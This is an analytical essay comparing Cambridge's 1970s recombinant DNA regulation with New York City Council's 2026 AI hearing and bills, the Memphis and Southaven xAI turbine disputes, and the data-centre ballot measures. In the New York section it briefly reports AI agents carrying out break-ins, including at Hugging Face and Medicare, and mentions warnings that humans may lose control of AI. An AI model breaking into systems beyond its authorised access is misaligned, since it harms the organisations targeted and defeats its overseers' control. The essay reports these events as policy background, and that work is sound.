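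A lay panel with enough time can learn from disagreement between experts. A secretary who cannot tell from a biologist's testimony whether a weakened bacterium would die in a sewer can put the same question to the biologist's opponent. If the two agree, the panel can probably rely on the answer. If they disagree, the panel has found a real uncertainty and can ask each of them what evidence would settle it. This only works with opponents who understand the research and are willing to testify, and Cambridge had such people at the same university.

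The board eventually concluded that nobody properly understood the risks or benefits of the research. It still had to decide which precautions would make an uncertain risk acceptable, and residents had as much right as scientists to an opinion on that.

One of the board's conditions, taken from a University of Michigan study, was that every P3 experiment use an "EK-2" host, a strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Hayes explained that some experiments that then required P4 might later be allowed at P3, so the board wanted one more safeguard, "at not much trouble to the researcher". The members relied on scientists for the claim that the weaker strain was safer, but decided for themselves that the extra safety was worth the trouble.

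Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who favoured the research, thought this condition went further than necessary. But both he and George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board. Wald said it had educated itself very successfully and had "exercised sober judgement". Wald's praise counts for more because the board had just recommended against his position.

### What Cambridge's law added

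In January 1977, the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH's guidelines, with some extra local conditions. Its formal role was only advisory, and Sherry Arnstein would normally have counted such a panel as tokenism. But the council it advised had already stopped the experiments and could turn its advice into law.

The council unanimously approved the board's recommendations on 7 February. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* describes a stormy meeting at which Vellucci proposed banning the research altogether and lost. He then voted for the recommendations but filed an affidavit to record that he still opposed them.

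The new law allowed experiments up to the P3 level with an EK-2 host and prohibited any that needed stronger containment. It created a five-member Cambridge Biohazards Committee to oversee all recombinant DNA work in the city. According to the National Library of Medicine, the law also went beyond the national guidelines by requiring each institution's research review committee to include representatives of the laboratory technicians, and by requiring specific safety training for workers. Technicians could expect to be among the first to fall ill if something escaped, so they had a strong interest in how well the rules worked.

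The NIH's guidelines already applied to university scientists with federal funding, so Harvard and MIT would have had to follow much of what the law required anyway. The board added the local conditions, the new committee and some of the delay. The law also covered private companies, which the national guidelines did not, and this became more important as companies moved into the field.

Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Biogen, one of the first companies in the field, was writing to the review board's chairman by December 1980. Some scholars of regional economies argue that the law helped, because companies that settled there knew which rules they would face and residents had already debated the research. This is plausible but hard to test, since companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. Berkeley and San Diego also sought to regulate the research,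 and both areas attracted many biotechnology companies. Local rules do not seem to have driven the industry away, but this does not show that they helped it.

Other critics think the board answered too narrow a question by considering only whether the research could take place safely. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that people at the time concentrated on accidental release and completely ignored deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. Science for the People had wanted a national moratorium that covered military research and lasted until there were democratic procedures for deciding about the technology. Some people believed that moving genes between species was wrong in itself. Safety measures such as better air filters do not address any of these objections. However, a city had no power over military research, and a panel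 asked to judge the purposes of genetic engineering might never have agreed on anything.

### Bringing the developers to New York

Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, called a hearing on AI for 5 October 2026. The hearing followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. Menin also wanted support for a set of new bills. She told Fortune that the council was not trying to "stifle innovation" (Gioino, 2026, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*).

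The council had invited the heads of the big developers. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to send somebody only after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. Meta also agreed. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not answer in time and received a subpoena. It was Menin's first subpoena as speaker, according to Tissera (2026) in *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk's SpaceXAI*.

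A city council cannot enforce a subpoena by itself. It has to ask the state Supreme Court, which in New York is a trial court, to order compliance, as ABC Color's *Grandes empresas de IA testificarán en una audiencia con legisladores* (2026) explains. SpaceXAI replied in a letter that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend.

The hearing lasted just over ten hours and 106 people spoke, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. None of the four companies' chief executives testified. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and the other three companies sent policy staff. They all appeared by video.

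Three former employees of the developers also spoke. Coxon said that nobody yet knew how to control any AI system, and that humanity would more likely than not lose control on the current path. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, asked for more transparency and slower development. Menin asked how the country should balance safety against competition with China. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, answered that the United States was racing to build its own adversary, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026).

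These witnesses could describe how decisions are made inside the companies, which councillors had no other way to learn, but they could not show anybody the current models. Coxon's estimate was his own judgement, and the councillors could not check it.

Menin also asked each company's representative to quantify the risk in the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know. She added that it didn't matter whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because none of those was acceptable, KSAT reported. Menin called the answer "flippant at best" and concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk.

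Dwyer had a point, because there is no accepted way to calculate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe, and a precise figure might have given the council false confidence. The Cambridge board also had to decide without knowing the risks. But Dwyer also said that developers should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that it will stay under human control. Without any mathematics, a council could ask to see that case for GPT-6 Astra and ask who checked it.

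Testimony under oath is also limited by what the witness knows, and the companies had chosen their own witnesses. Members asked about a report that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dwyer replied that she had not taken part in the decision and didn't know whether that was the reason, according to Dugan in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*.

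### What the ten bills would do

The New York council was considering ten bills. Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* and ABC Color's *El Concejo de Nueva York sienta a OpenAI, Google y Meta* (2026) describe most of them. Tomkowitz's *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (2026) gives the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a national business lobby.

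| Subject | Proposal | Response of the US Chamber of Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review and shutdown | Nobody could market, sell or deploy certain models in the city without validation by a third party and a way for a human operator to shut them down. Penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. | Would work as an approval system and could catch low-risk software. Wants it limited to high-risk uses. |
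| Liability | People harmed by foreseeable misuse of an AI system could sue a company that had failed to take reasonable precautions. | Opposes it as an invitation to speculative lawsuits. |
| Rewards | A person whose complaint led the city to recover money could receive 25 per cent of it. | Opposes it for the same reason. |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and some contractors could report serious AI-related threats to public health or safety without retaliation. | Supports protection for reports made in good faith. |
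| Incident reports | Companies would disclose certain safety incidents, and city agencies might have to report theirs within 24 hours. | Supports transparency but wants time to verify the facts. |
| Faked images of officials | Fines of up to $2,500 for each manipulated depiction of an official or candidate who had refused permission in advance. | Supports action on harmful fakes but wants narrow rules. |

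Other bills dealt with chatbots, disclosure and emergency planning.

The review bill comes closest to giving the city a trusted intermediary. The review would cover performance, privacy, safety, and unequal effects on different groups. The bill's value would depend on whether the validator could inspect a model or only ask it questions, as any customer can.

Tomkowitz reasonably objects that several of the bills demand compliance with standards that nobody has written yet. Councillors in Cambridge could write "P3" and "EK-2" into a law because scientists and the NIH had already defined those terms. New York has no comparable public scale for rating the chance that a model will escape human control, so someone would have to create one before a validator could pass or fail a model.

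Menin herself asked the companies how a shutdown mechanism would work. Coxon thought it might help in the short term but would not be enough in the long run. The bill also covers only models on sale or in use in New York, so it would not have stopped the internal OpenAI agents behind the break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare.

The rewards and protections for whistleblowers would help with the council's basic difficulty, its lack of inside information. An engineer who has seen a failed safety test knows something that no resident could discover. The reward would give her a reason to tell the city, and the protection would reduce her risk in doing so. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) quotes Menin crediting whistleblowers with the world's knowledge of the dangers. That gives them too much credit, since the companies themselves disclosed the break-in at Hugging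 Face, but employees can reveal what a company would prefer not to disclose.

### After the hearing

Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's AI company in February, agreed to testify two days later, according to TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI*. On 16 October Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior government affairs director at SpaceX, answered questions from the council's technology committee. The threat of going to court was enough to get SpaceX to testify, so no judge decided how far the council's power over an AI developer extends.

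The bills have moved more slowly. On the day SpaceX testified, CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* reported that the council was still considering all ten. The Chamber published its objections ten days later.

In the meantime the council passed a narrower rule about algorithms. On 12 November it voted 44–5 to ban surveillance pricing, in which a business uses personal data to charge people different prices for the same thing. Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* reports penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. The city's consumer protection department will investigate complaints. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who supports the ban, had 30 days to sign or veto it, and it would become law if he did neither.

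This rule is much easier for a city to enforce than one about catastrophic risk. A single shopper can't tell that a price is personalized, but two can compare receipts. The council cited an investigation in which the price of a television rose from $499.99 to $599.99 once the customer had driven into the shop's car park. An inspector could repeat that test without seeing the algorithm.

### Why New York's experts were harder to use

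New York's council heard experts who disagreed, just as the Cambridge board had, but it gave them far less time. Its 106 speakers shared ten hours, or under six minutes each, including councillors' questions. At that pace, a member can hear one expert's warning and another's reassurance but can hardly ask either to respond to the other. A smaller panel meeting for months could have done so. The council could still appoint a panel of residents to hear 75 hours of testimony, since nothing about AI prevents it.

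Unequal access to evidence would be a problem even for a panel that took its time. In Cambridge, critics such as Wald, a biologist at the university that wanted the new laboratory, could judge their colleagues' claims as insiders. Councillors' representatives could also visit the laboratories. In New York, the witnesses who could examine current models worked for the companies that sell them, while the critics had left and were relying on what they remembered or had since read. If Graham and Coxon disagreed about a model that Anthropic built after Coxon's departure, a panel would be hearing from only one person who had seen the evidence. Independent researchers with full access to the models could fill that gap, and the review bill might eventually produce some.

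New York also had less power to delay anyone. Cambridge began with a moratorium, which gave the universities a strong reason to cooperate, because they could not start their P3 experiments until the board finished its work. AI companies could keep training and selling models while New York's councillors deliberated. ABC Color's *SpaceX testifica ante el Concejo de Nueva York sobre los riesgos* (2026) reports that Menin asked the four companies to promise under oath not to release a model that had failed an internal or independent test. The council could not hold back a release while it waited for an answer.

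### What a city is allowed to regulate

Cambridge could govern the laboratories because they were in the city. Even so, Councillor Barbara Ackerman remarked that scientists who could not work in their laboratories would work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. Nearly all frontier AI work happens outside New York City's jurisdiction. A local government can use planning law to influence the construction of a data centre in its area, but New York City's planning law does not apply to one in Tennessee.

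New York City has authority over what people and businesses do with AI inside its boundaries. In 2021 it passed a law on automated hiring tools that was intended to reduce discrimination. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the country. The city can also set rules for its own departments. In November 2025 the council passed the GUARD Act, a package that created an office to oversee AI in city government and a public directory of the systems the office has reviewed, according to the New York City Council's *City Council establishes new AI oversight office other AI initiatives* (2025).

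Rules on sales can also have effects outside the city. New York is a large market, so a developer might have a model validated for all its customers rather than lose those in New York. It might instead keep the product out of the city, in which case residents would lose a useful tool and the developer would go on training as before. The choice would depend largely on the cost of validation and on how many other places required it.

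State and federal governments can also overrule a city, which lawyers call preemption. In New York, a local law gives way when a state law forbids it, conflicts with it, or covers the subject so completely that it leaves no room for local rules. Federal law can override state and city law in much the same ways. Courts may also strike down a local rule that burdens trade between states too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject.

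Federal policy in the autumn of 2026 left cities some room to act. KSAT described Congress as inactive on AI at the time of the hearing. President Trump opposed strict regulation and had just signed an agreement with the companies, but its steps were voluntary. Such an agreement does not override a city's laws, though a new federal statute could. Alice Friend, Google's representative at the hearing, asked for a "comprehensive" federal framework. Companies often support national rules partly because one set is cheaper to follow than fifty, and they would gain most from a statute that prevented states and cities from adding their own rules.

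New York State is a closer source of conflict. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, regulates the developers of frontier models. Tomkowitz urges the council to consider whether its bills are still necessary now that the state has acted, and warns that companies working in several places could face conflicting duties. He questions whether the bills are wise, but does not claim that state law already forbids them. If the council passes them, a developer could still make that claim in court. The claim would probably be strongest against the bills that set safety duties for developers, because they come closest to what the state regulates, and weaker against rules on faked pictures of candidates.

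The ban on surveillance pricing may raise the question sooner. Infobae's *Nueva York prohíbe los precios personalizados mediante datos de consumidores* (2026) reported that the state legislature had passed a similar ban, which was waiting for the governor's signature in mid-November. The city's version makes an allowance for small businesses that the state's proposal did not. If both take effect, a shop will have to obey both unless a court finds that the state's law overrides the city's.

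Preemption depends on how the higher government writes its rules. The NIH's guidelines set requirements for federally funded scientists, and Cambridge added to them. A federal AI law that also set a minimum would leave New York free to require more, while one that set a national maximum would block most of the council's bills.

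## Residents and data centres: Memphis and the votes of November 2026

American towns and counties have clear authority over the buildings that frontier AI needs. A data centre is a warehouse of computers with its own cooling and power supply. Developers use the largest ones to train models and run them for customers. A company usually needs suitably zoned land, electricity, permits for any pollution and often a tax break to open one, which gives nearby residents some leverage.

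Residents of Memphis, Tennessee, used pollution law against a data centre that was already running. In November 2026, voters in dozens of other places tried to limit data centres before anyone built them.

### Turbines without permits

In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI, the Musk company now known as SpaceXAI, would build the "world's largest supercomputer" in the city to train its chatbot, Grok. Local officials had negotiated with the company in private for months. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* says residents were the first to notice rows of gas turbines on the site, which the company called Colossus 1. Gas Outlook reports that the company had trouble connecting to the grid and brought in the turbines to generate its own electricity by burning gas.

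The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group, represents xAI's opponents, so its account comes from one side of the dispute. After hearing from residents, it asked the county health department on 1 August 2024 for any permits covering the turbines, and the department had none. In January 2025 xAI applied for permission to run 15 turbines.

That spring the lawyers obtained aerial photographs with the help of SouthWings, an organisation that arranges flights. The photographs showed 35 turbines. The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said that only 15 were running. The lawyers arranged a second flight with a thermal camera, and the images showed 33 of the 35 giving off heat.

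### Measuring from outside the fence

Everything warm gives off infrared radiation, and the amount rises steeply with temperature. It is proportional to the fourth power of the absolute temperature, which is the temperature in degrees Celsius plus 273. The exhaust of a gas turbine is typically around 500°C, while the ground nearby might be at 20°C. Metal as hot as the exhaust would radiate far more than the same area of ground:

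(773 ÷ 293)⁴ ≈ 48

With a difference that large, a camera in an aircraft can easily distinguish a hot turbine from a cold one. The owner can do little to prevent this, because a turbine turns less than half of its fuel's energy into electricity and most of the rest leaves as hot exhaust. Noise and fumes also cross the property line, and satellites can detect some gases. A factory's neighbours can therefore measure much of what affects them without the owner's consent. But a model's weights stay on the company's computers and emit nothing that a neighbour could measure.

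Thermal images show which turbines were hot at one moment, but not how hard each was running or what was in the exhaust. They could not prove what had been running when the mayor spoke some days earlier. An expert has to combine the number of turbines with the emission rates of each model to estimate tonnes of pollution. Changes in measured air quality are also hard to attribute to the turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center cites a study based on NASA data in which nitrogen dioxide, a gas that contributes to smog, rose by 3 per cent after xAI arrived, but a change that small could also come from traffic or weather.

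These gaps mattered less because the first legal question was whether the turbines had permits. The lawyers argued in the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* that the site needed the kind of permit the law requires of major polluters. They could make that case without any document from xAI, using a count of the turbines and the county's reply to their records request.

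### What followed in Memphis

On 25 April 2025, hundreds of residents attended a hearing on the permit, and everyone who commented opposed it. In June the lawyers notified xAI that the NAACP, a national civil rights organisation, intended to sue. The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters, but they must first give 60 days' notice.

The company then removed the turbines that its application did not cover. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*, it removed 20 of the 35 and kept 15, which had permits. The threat of a lawsuit probably wasn't the only reason. The NAACP's announcement of the notice mentions satellite images in which some equipment was already gone, and the local utility was working on the grid connection that xAI had lacked.

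On 2 July the health department approved the 15 turbines. The NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed. xAI said it was following all local and federal rules and called the appeal "politically driven", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s xAI Under Fire In Memphis Over Gas Emissions* (2025). In December a county board heard seven hours of argument and dismissed the appeal as moot, meaning a ruling would no longer have a practical effect. In August the city council had voted to spend 25 per cent of the tax revenue from xAI in the communities closest to its facilities.

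### The same dispute across the state line

On the day of the appeal, an xAI affiliate bought a former power station site in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from the company's second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2. Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that month that turbines on trailers were "mobile" and "temporary" and needed no air permit. In Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, Krystal Polk, whose family home is across the street from the site, said she had no idea xAI was coming until black fences went up. Neighbours' noise complaints in November 2025 were the first public sign that turbines were running there.

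In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stated in a revised rule that even portable turbines need permits. The campaigners welcomed the rule, but the EPA was restating a policy it had held for decades and may well have issued the rule without their pressure. Nearly two weeks later Floodlight, a non-profit newsroom, flew a thermal drone near the site. Experts who studied the footage counted 15 turbines running without permits. Mississippi's regulator replied that the rule left the decision to the state. In March the regulator approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines, three weeks after a hearing where nobody spoke in favour.

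The NAACP sued in April. In its complaint, it counted at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts and estimated that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. The court has not yet tested these figures.

In June the US Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that only the federal government could decide whether such suits continued, and that this one threatened national security because the Pentagon uses a version of Grok for intelligence and targeting. Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could take part but could not end the case. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that she did not consider the national security concerns relevant. On 30 October she rejected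 xAI's request to dismiss the case and held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan.

These rulings could affect other data centres that run on turbines mounted on trailers. The large law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026), expects appeals on issues with "substantial implications" for similar cases. On 30 November the government asked for permission to appeal, according to Setty's *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (2026).

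Brown has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. In May the NAACP asked her for an injunction, a court order that would stop the turbines while the case continues, but she had not ruled on the request by early November. Meanwhile, the number of turbines has grown to 69, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The state has let some of them run for five months beyond its usual 12-month limit.

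Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that the company said in August it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* reports that all 69 should be gone by July 2027. The company applied for the permanent plant before the NAACP sued, so the lawsuit did not prompt the plan, but it may have made the company more willing to commit to a date.

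Residents and their lawyers found out what was on both sites more reliably than local officials did. That helped get 20 turbines removed in Memphis, but in Southaven the company more than doubled the number of turbines while the lawsuit was in progress.

### Counting the November votes

Capital B, a news organisation that covers Black communities, traces much of the national opposition to data centres to Memphis. On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, ballots around the country included measures on data centres. More than half had started with citizens' petitions rather than elected officials.

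National Law Review counted 41 local measures in 10 states and found that voters chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them. A "no" can count as a vote for limits, as when voters refused to open public land to data centres. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) gives the same total, which it took from the tracker Data Centers on the Ballot.

Other counts are higher. Common Dreams reported 43 wins for restrictions out of 44, and *US midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, cites a count of at least 45 measures by the consultancy Redbud Consulting. Part of the difference may come from Wilmington, Ohio, where residents voted separately on four zoning changes. Counting Wilmington four times instead of once would explain why reports on Ohio mention either 18 communities or 21 measures, and would also raise the total from 41 to 44.

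The radio station WOWO relayed an early figure of 47 measures on ballots nationwide, with two results still undecided. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, written for the election reference site Ballotpedia, also counted 47, but for the whole year up to 13 November, and found that voters chose limits in 46 of them. The Ballotpedia total includes earlier votes such as one in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where 66 per cent chose to require voters' approval for certain large tax-financed developments (Ballotpedia, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*). In all the counts, restrictions won nearly everywhere, and where an exception is named, it is Harwood, North Dakota.

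The measures varied widely. Many, particularly in the Midwest, capped a data centre's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Several towns in Maine paused construction for 180 days, while one Kansas measure placed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centres and removed three city commissioners who had approved one for Meta a year earlier.

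By contrast, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, authorised up to $55 billion in industrial revenue bonds on 1 December for a data centre already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). With such bonds, a city typically borrows on a company's behalf and leases the property to it, and the company repays the debt. In Clarksville the company will also make agreed payments in place of ordinary taxes. Residents had forced the vote by collecting 425 signatures against each of two council ordinances. The ballot covered only the financing, so a "no" might have made the project more expensive but would not have forbidden it.

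### How Upper Sandusky qualified for the ballot

Smartland Energy wanted to build a 150-megawatt gas power station in Upper Sandusky, a small city in north-west Ohio, and sell the electricity to a data centre next door. The whole project was worth about $900 million. Smartland said it would not build or run the data centre, and it had no named customer. Residents filled public meetings and questioned the approval process until the company withdrew its zoning request.

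They still wanted a lasting rule. Lawyers at Conserve Ohio, a campaign group, helped them draft an amendment to the city's charter that would prohibit data centres with an electrical demand above 25 megawatts. To put it on the ballot, they needed signatures from registered city voters. According to Angela Huffman, a local organiser and president of the campaign group Farm Action, in an article quoted by Common Dreams, officials first told the residents that 155 valid signatures would be enough. The residents handed in 301 on 3 August.

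Officials accepted only 192 of these, and then told the group the charter required 212. Volunteers went out again with hours left before the deadline, and on 5 August they submitted another 50 signatures, of which officials accepted 37. This brought the total to 229, which was 17 more than required. Officials had rejected about a third of the 351 signatures, so a group that had collected exactly the required number would have failed. In November nearly 77 per cent of voters approved the amendment.

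Smartland had already withdrawn its original application under pressure from residents, so the vote affects future applications from Smartland or other companies. A council can usually reverse its own zoning decision at a later meeting, whereas in Ohio only voters can amend a city charter. Smartland said it respected the result and would take time to evaluate it.

Petitions elsewhere have failed on procedural grounds. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions did not include legal descriptions of the land. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that voters could not hold a referendum on a tax incentive. Lawyers who know the rules, like those who helped Upper Sandusky, can matter as much to these campaigns as anyone who understands data centres.

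### Why Harwood voted no

Harwood has between 800 and 950 residents and lies about ten miles from Fargo. Applied Digital, a Texas company that builds data centres, had first considered Fargo but objected to the city's building and franchise fees. In September 2025 Harwood's council rezoned 320 acres for the company. Residents had learned of the project only about three weeks before the rezoning, and construction of the $3 billion, 280-megawatt campus also began in September, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026), which relays reporting by Fortune.

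Michael Swartz, a local software developer, organised a group called Voices of Harwood. It proposed a charter amendment requiring future large industrial projects to undergo an independent professional review and at least one public hearing. The city would also have had to publish more information and give written findings based on substantial evidence (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The amendment would have given residents a trusted intermediary. The group needed 40 signatures and collected 91 in three days.

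The amendment lost by 325 votes to 105. Swartz said the wording on the ballot differed significantly from what his group had submitted, and that he would have voted against the version voters saw. Mayor Blake Hankey and the regional chamber of commerce campaigned against the amendment. The chamber said the amendment would cost taxpayers an extra $300,000 to $544,000 and drive away projects. Swartz, who had paid for much of his campaign himself, said the chamber sent a mailing for every one he sent.

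Voters also had a financial reason to say no. Hankey expected $1.65 million in taxes from the data centre by 2028, or roughly $1,750 for each of about 940 residents. Councilman Chris Higgins warned that Applied Digital might respond to the amendment by taking its land out of the city, which would then lose the taxes. Because the amendment would not have applied to the existing campus, residents who disliked the campus would have risked that revenue for more say over the next project, without getting rid of the campus. Hankey rejected the idea that the result was simply a referendum on data centres.

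Upper Sandusky had no data centre and no income to lose when it voted. Harwood and Clarksville both had projects under construction that came with money, and both sided with the developer's supporters. Late notice may therefore lastingly weaken residents' influence, because if they hear about a project just before construction begins, their town may depend on it by the time they vote. Piqua is a counterexample, because its voters punished commissioners for a project the commissioners had already approved.

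### Tax revenue, jobs and bills

Supporters argue that data centres bring in large amounts of tax and need few public services. Callaway County, Missouri, has no planning or zoning rules that could stop one, but it can grant tax breaks, and it used that power to bargain with Crusoe, which builds data centres for AI. Crusoe agreed to a closed-loop cooling system, which recirculates its water and can use up to 70 per cent less than a cheaper design. It will also spend about $20 million on community projects, including a centre for emergency calls. In exchange, the county would reduce part of Crusoe's tax bill by up to 80 per cent, according to KBIA's *'The wild, wild west'* (2026). Jessica Slisz of Protect Callaway County, a volunteer group, had not wanted the data centre but came to see the agreement as the residents' best chance to influence it.

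The county's commissioners approved the deal unanimously on 1 December. KBIA's *Callaway County approves tax break for potential data center* (2026) reports that the ambulance district, a fire department and the local electricity cooperative supported it, and that a school district supported it conditionally. The school district hopes to raise teachers' pay without a higher levy on residents.

Estimates of the benefit vary widely even within this one county. A commissioner expected more than $100 million in taxes each year, whereas Crusoe's representative put the total at almost $100 million over 25 years. An analysis for the county projected $227 million for fire services and nearly $500 million for schools over the same 25 years. These figures may cover different payments, and residents would need to know what each one includes to judge the bargain.

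The industry also promises jobs. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said that communities that reject projects could miss out on economic opportunities. Construction can employ many people for a few years, but a finished data centre employs few people relative to its cost, so tax revenue is usually the larger lasting benefit.

Supporters and opponents also disagree about electricity bills. The head of Callaway's cooperative said its 13,000 members would face smaller rate increases with the data centre than without it. This is possible because a large customer can share the fixed costs of lines and equipment. But a Cornell University study found that data centres had raised wholesale electricity prices, with the burden falling hardest on poorer rural households, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*. Both claims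 could be right, since a cooperative's members might pay less towards its lines but more for the electricity itself.

### Blocked, delayed or built somewhere else

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, across 49 states. Rogelberg describes Data Center Watch as a research firm and names Miquel Vila as its lead researcher. Data Center Watch sells detailed versions of its reports, and its public summary doesn't name an owner or funder.

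The summary's $130 billion total includes both blocked and delayed projects. When a company abandons a project, residents have stopped it, at least on that site, but a delayed project may still open a year later. The total is therefore the most that opposition could have stopped in that quarter, and the true figure is probably much lower.

It can also be hard to say what stopped a project. Natelli Investments withdrew a proposal for a 250-megawatt data centre in Wake County, North Carolina, after protests and petitions. The company blamed changes to zoning rules that had delayed construction. Residents may have helped bring about those changes, but projects also stall because of regulation and old or overloaded electricity grids.

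New restrictions often don't apply to projects that already have approval. State law may give a developer vested rights to finish a project under the rules in force when it got its approval or began serious work, though the details differ by state. Politicians sometimes add other exemptions. A year-long moratorium proposed in Pulaski County, Arkansas, would have exempted a planned data centre that could eventually need a gigawatt of power. One member of the county's governing body defended the exemption by citing how much the company had already invested, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Arkansas County's Data Center Moratorium Failed Over Vote Miscount* (2026). The moratorium failed because a recount found only eight of the ten votes required.

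Restrictions on new data centres can benefit companies that already have them. National Law Review tells industry readers that existing sites and fully approved projects are becoming more valuable, because new limits reduce competition and may raise rents. A rule that residents passed to restrain the companies with the most computing power could therefore help those companies.

A company can also go to another town. Applied Digital went from Fargo to Harwood, though it did so because of fees, not protests. The evidence is weaker for the Southaven site, which is often taken as another example. An xAI affiliate bought the site on the same day that opponents filed their appeal, so the appeal is very unlikely to have caused the purchase, and xAI needed more electricity for Colossus 2 in any case. Southaven does show how quickly a dispute can start again under a different regulator.

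Several concessions support the view that local pressure restrains companies. Crusoe agreed to save water. Weakley reports in *Osawatomie residents continue to speak out against hyperscale data center* that Alcove Development reduced its planned buildings in Osawatomie, Kansas, to a single storey after hearing from residents. Many neighbours were still dissatisfied, but the planning commission advanced the project by five votes to three. Days after the November elections, an industry group, Infrastructure for America, announced a voluntary pledge on transparency, community investment and avoiding strain on local power and water. The timing is good evidence that companies noticed the result, but a voluntary pledge does little to show that they will build differently. Crusoe's commitments are firmer because the county obtained them in exchange for a tax break.

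Developers would find statewide restrictions harder to avoid by moving. In 2026, New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centres. Maine's proposal for a statewide ban failed by one vote in its House. The new governors of Texas, Georgia and Ohio campaigned for tougher oversight. Local campaigns also continue. Denton, Texas, adopted a 90-day pause in December. According to WSB Radio's *Special election set for voters to decide on $17 billion Coweta County*, voters in Coweta County, Georgia, will decide on 12 January 2027 whether to remove data centres from the county's zoning rules, and the result could affect a $17 billion project.

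### Whether this reaches frontier AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2 had a power capacity of about 946 megawatts, the most of any AI data centre in operation. A town with a 25-megawatt cap allows a data centre about one thirty-eighth of that size:

946 ÷ 25 ≈ 38

Nobody could build anything like Colossus 2 in such a town, but a modest data centre for ordinary business would still be legal. However, the United States has more than 19,000 municipalities, and only a few dozen communities voted for limits in November. A company that needs a gigawatt of power only has to find one place that will accept it.

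Most residents who campaign against data centres object mainly to higher bills, water use, noise and secret negotiations, and are not trying to control AI models. A company could address all of these complaints and still train exactly the model it had planned. Huffman says she does not oppose AI in general. But in a CBS News exit poll, voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed data centres in their community, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. Some people may vote against a data centre partly because nobody has asked them about AI itself.

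Residents also rarely deal with the company that makes the AI model. Harwood negotiated with Applied Digital, whose campus was expected to serve Oracle, a cloud company that rents out computers. Upper Sandusky faced a power company with no named customer. A town cannot easily impose conditions on an AI developer it never meets, and the same computers can run a different company's model a year later.

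Even when the developer takes part in negotiations, American courts generally expect the conditions of a building permit to relate to the effects of the building. A planning board's demand for quieter fans is therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge than a demand for the results of a model's safety tests. A county has more freedom when it negotiates a tax break, because the company wants the break and can agree to terms that planning law would not allow the county to impose. In principle, a county could ask a developer to report serious AI incidents in return for lower taxes, but the commitments Callaway County obtained concern water, noise and money.

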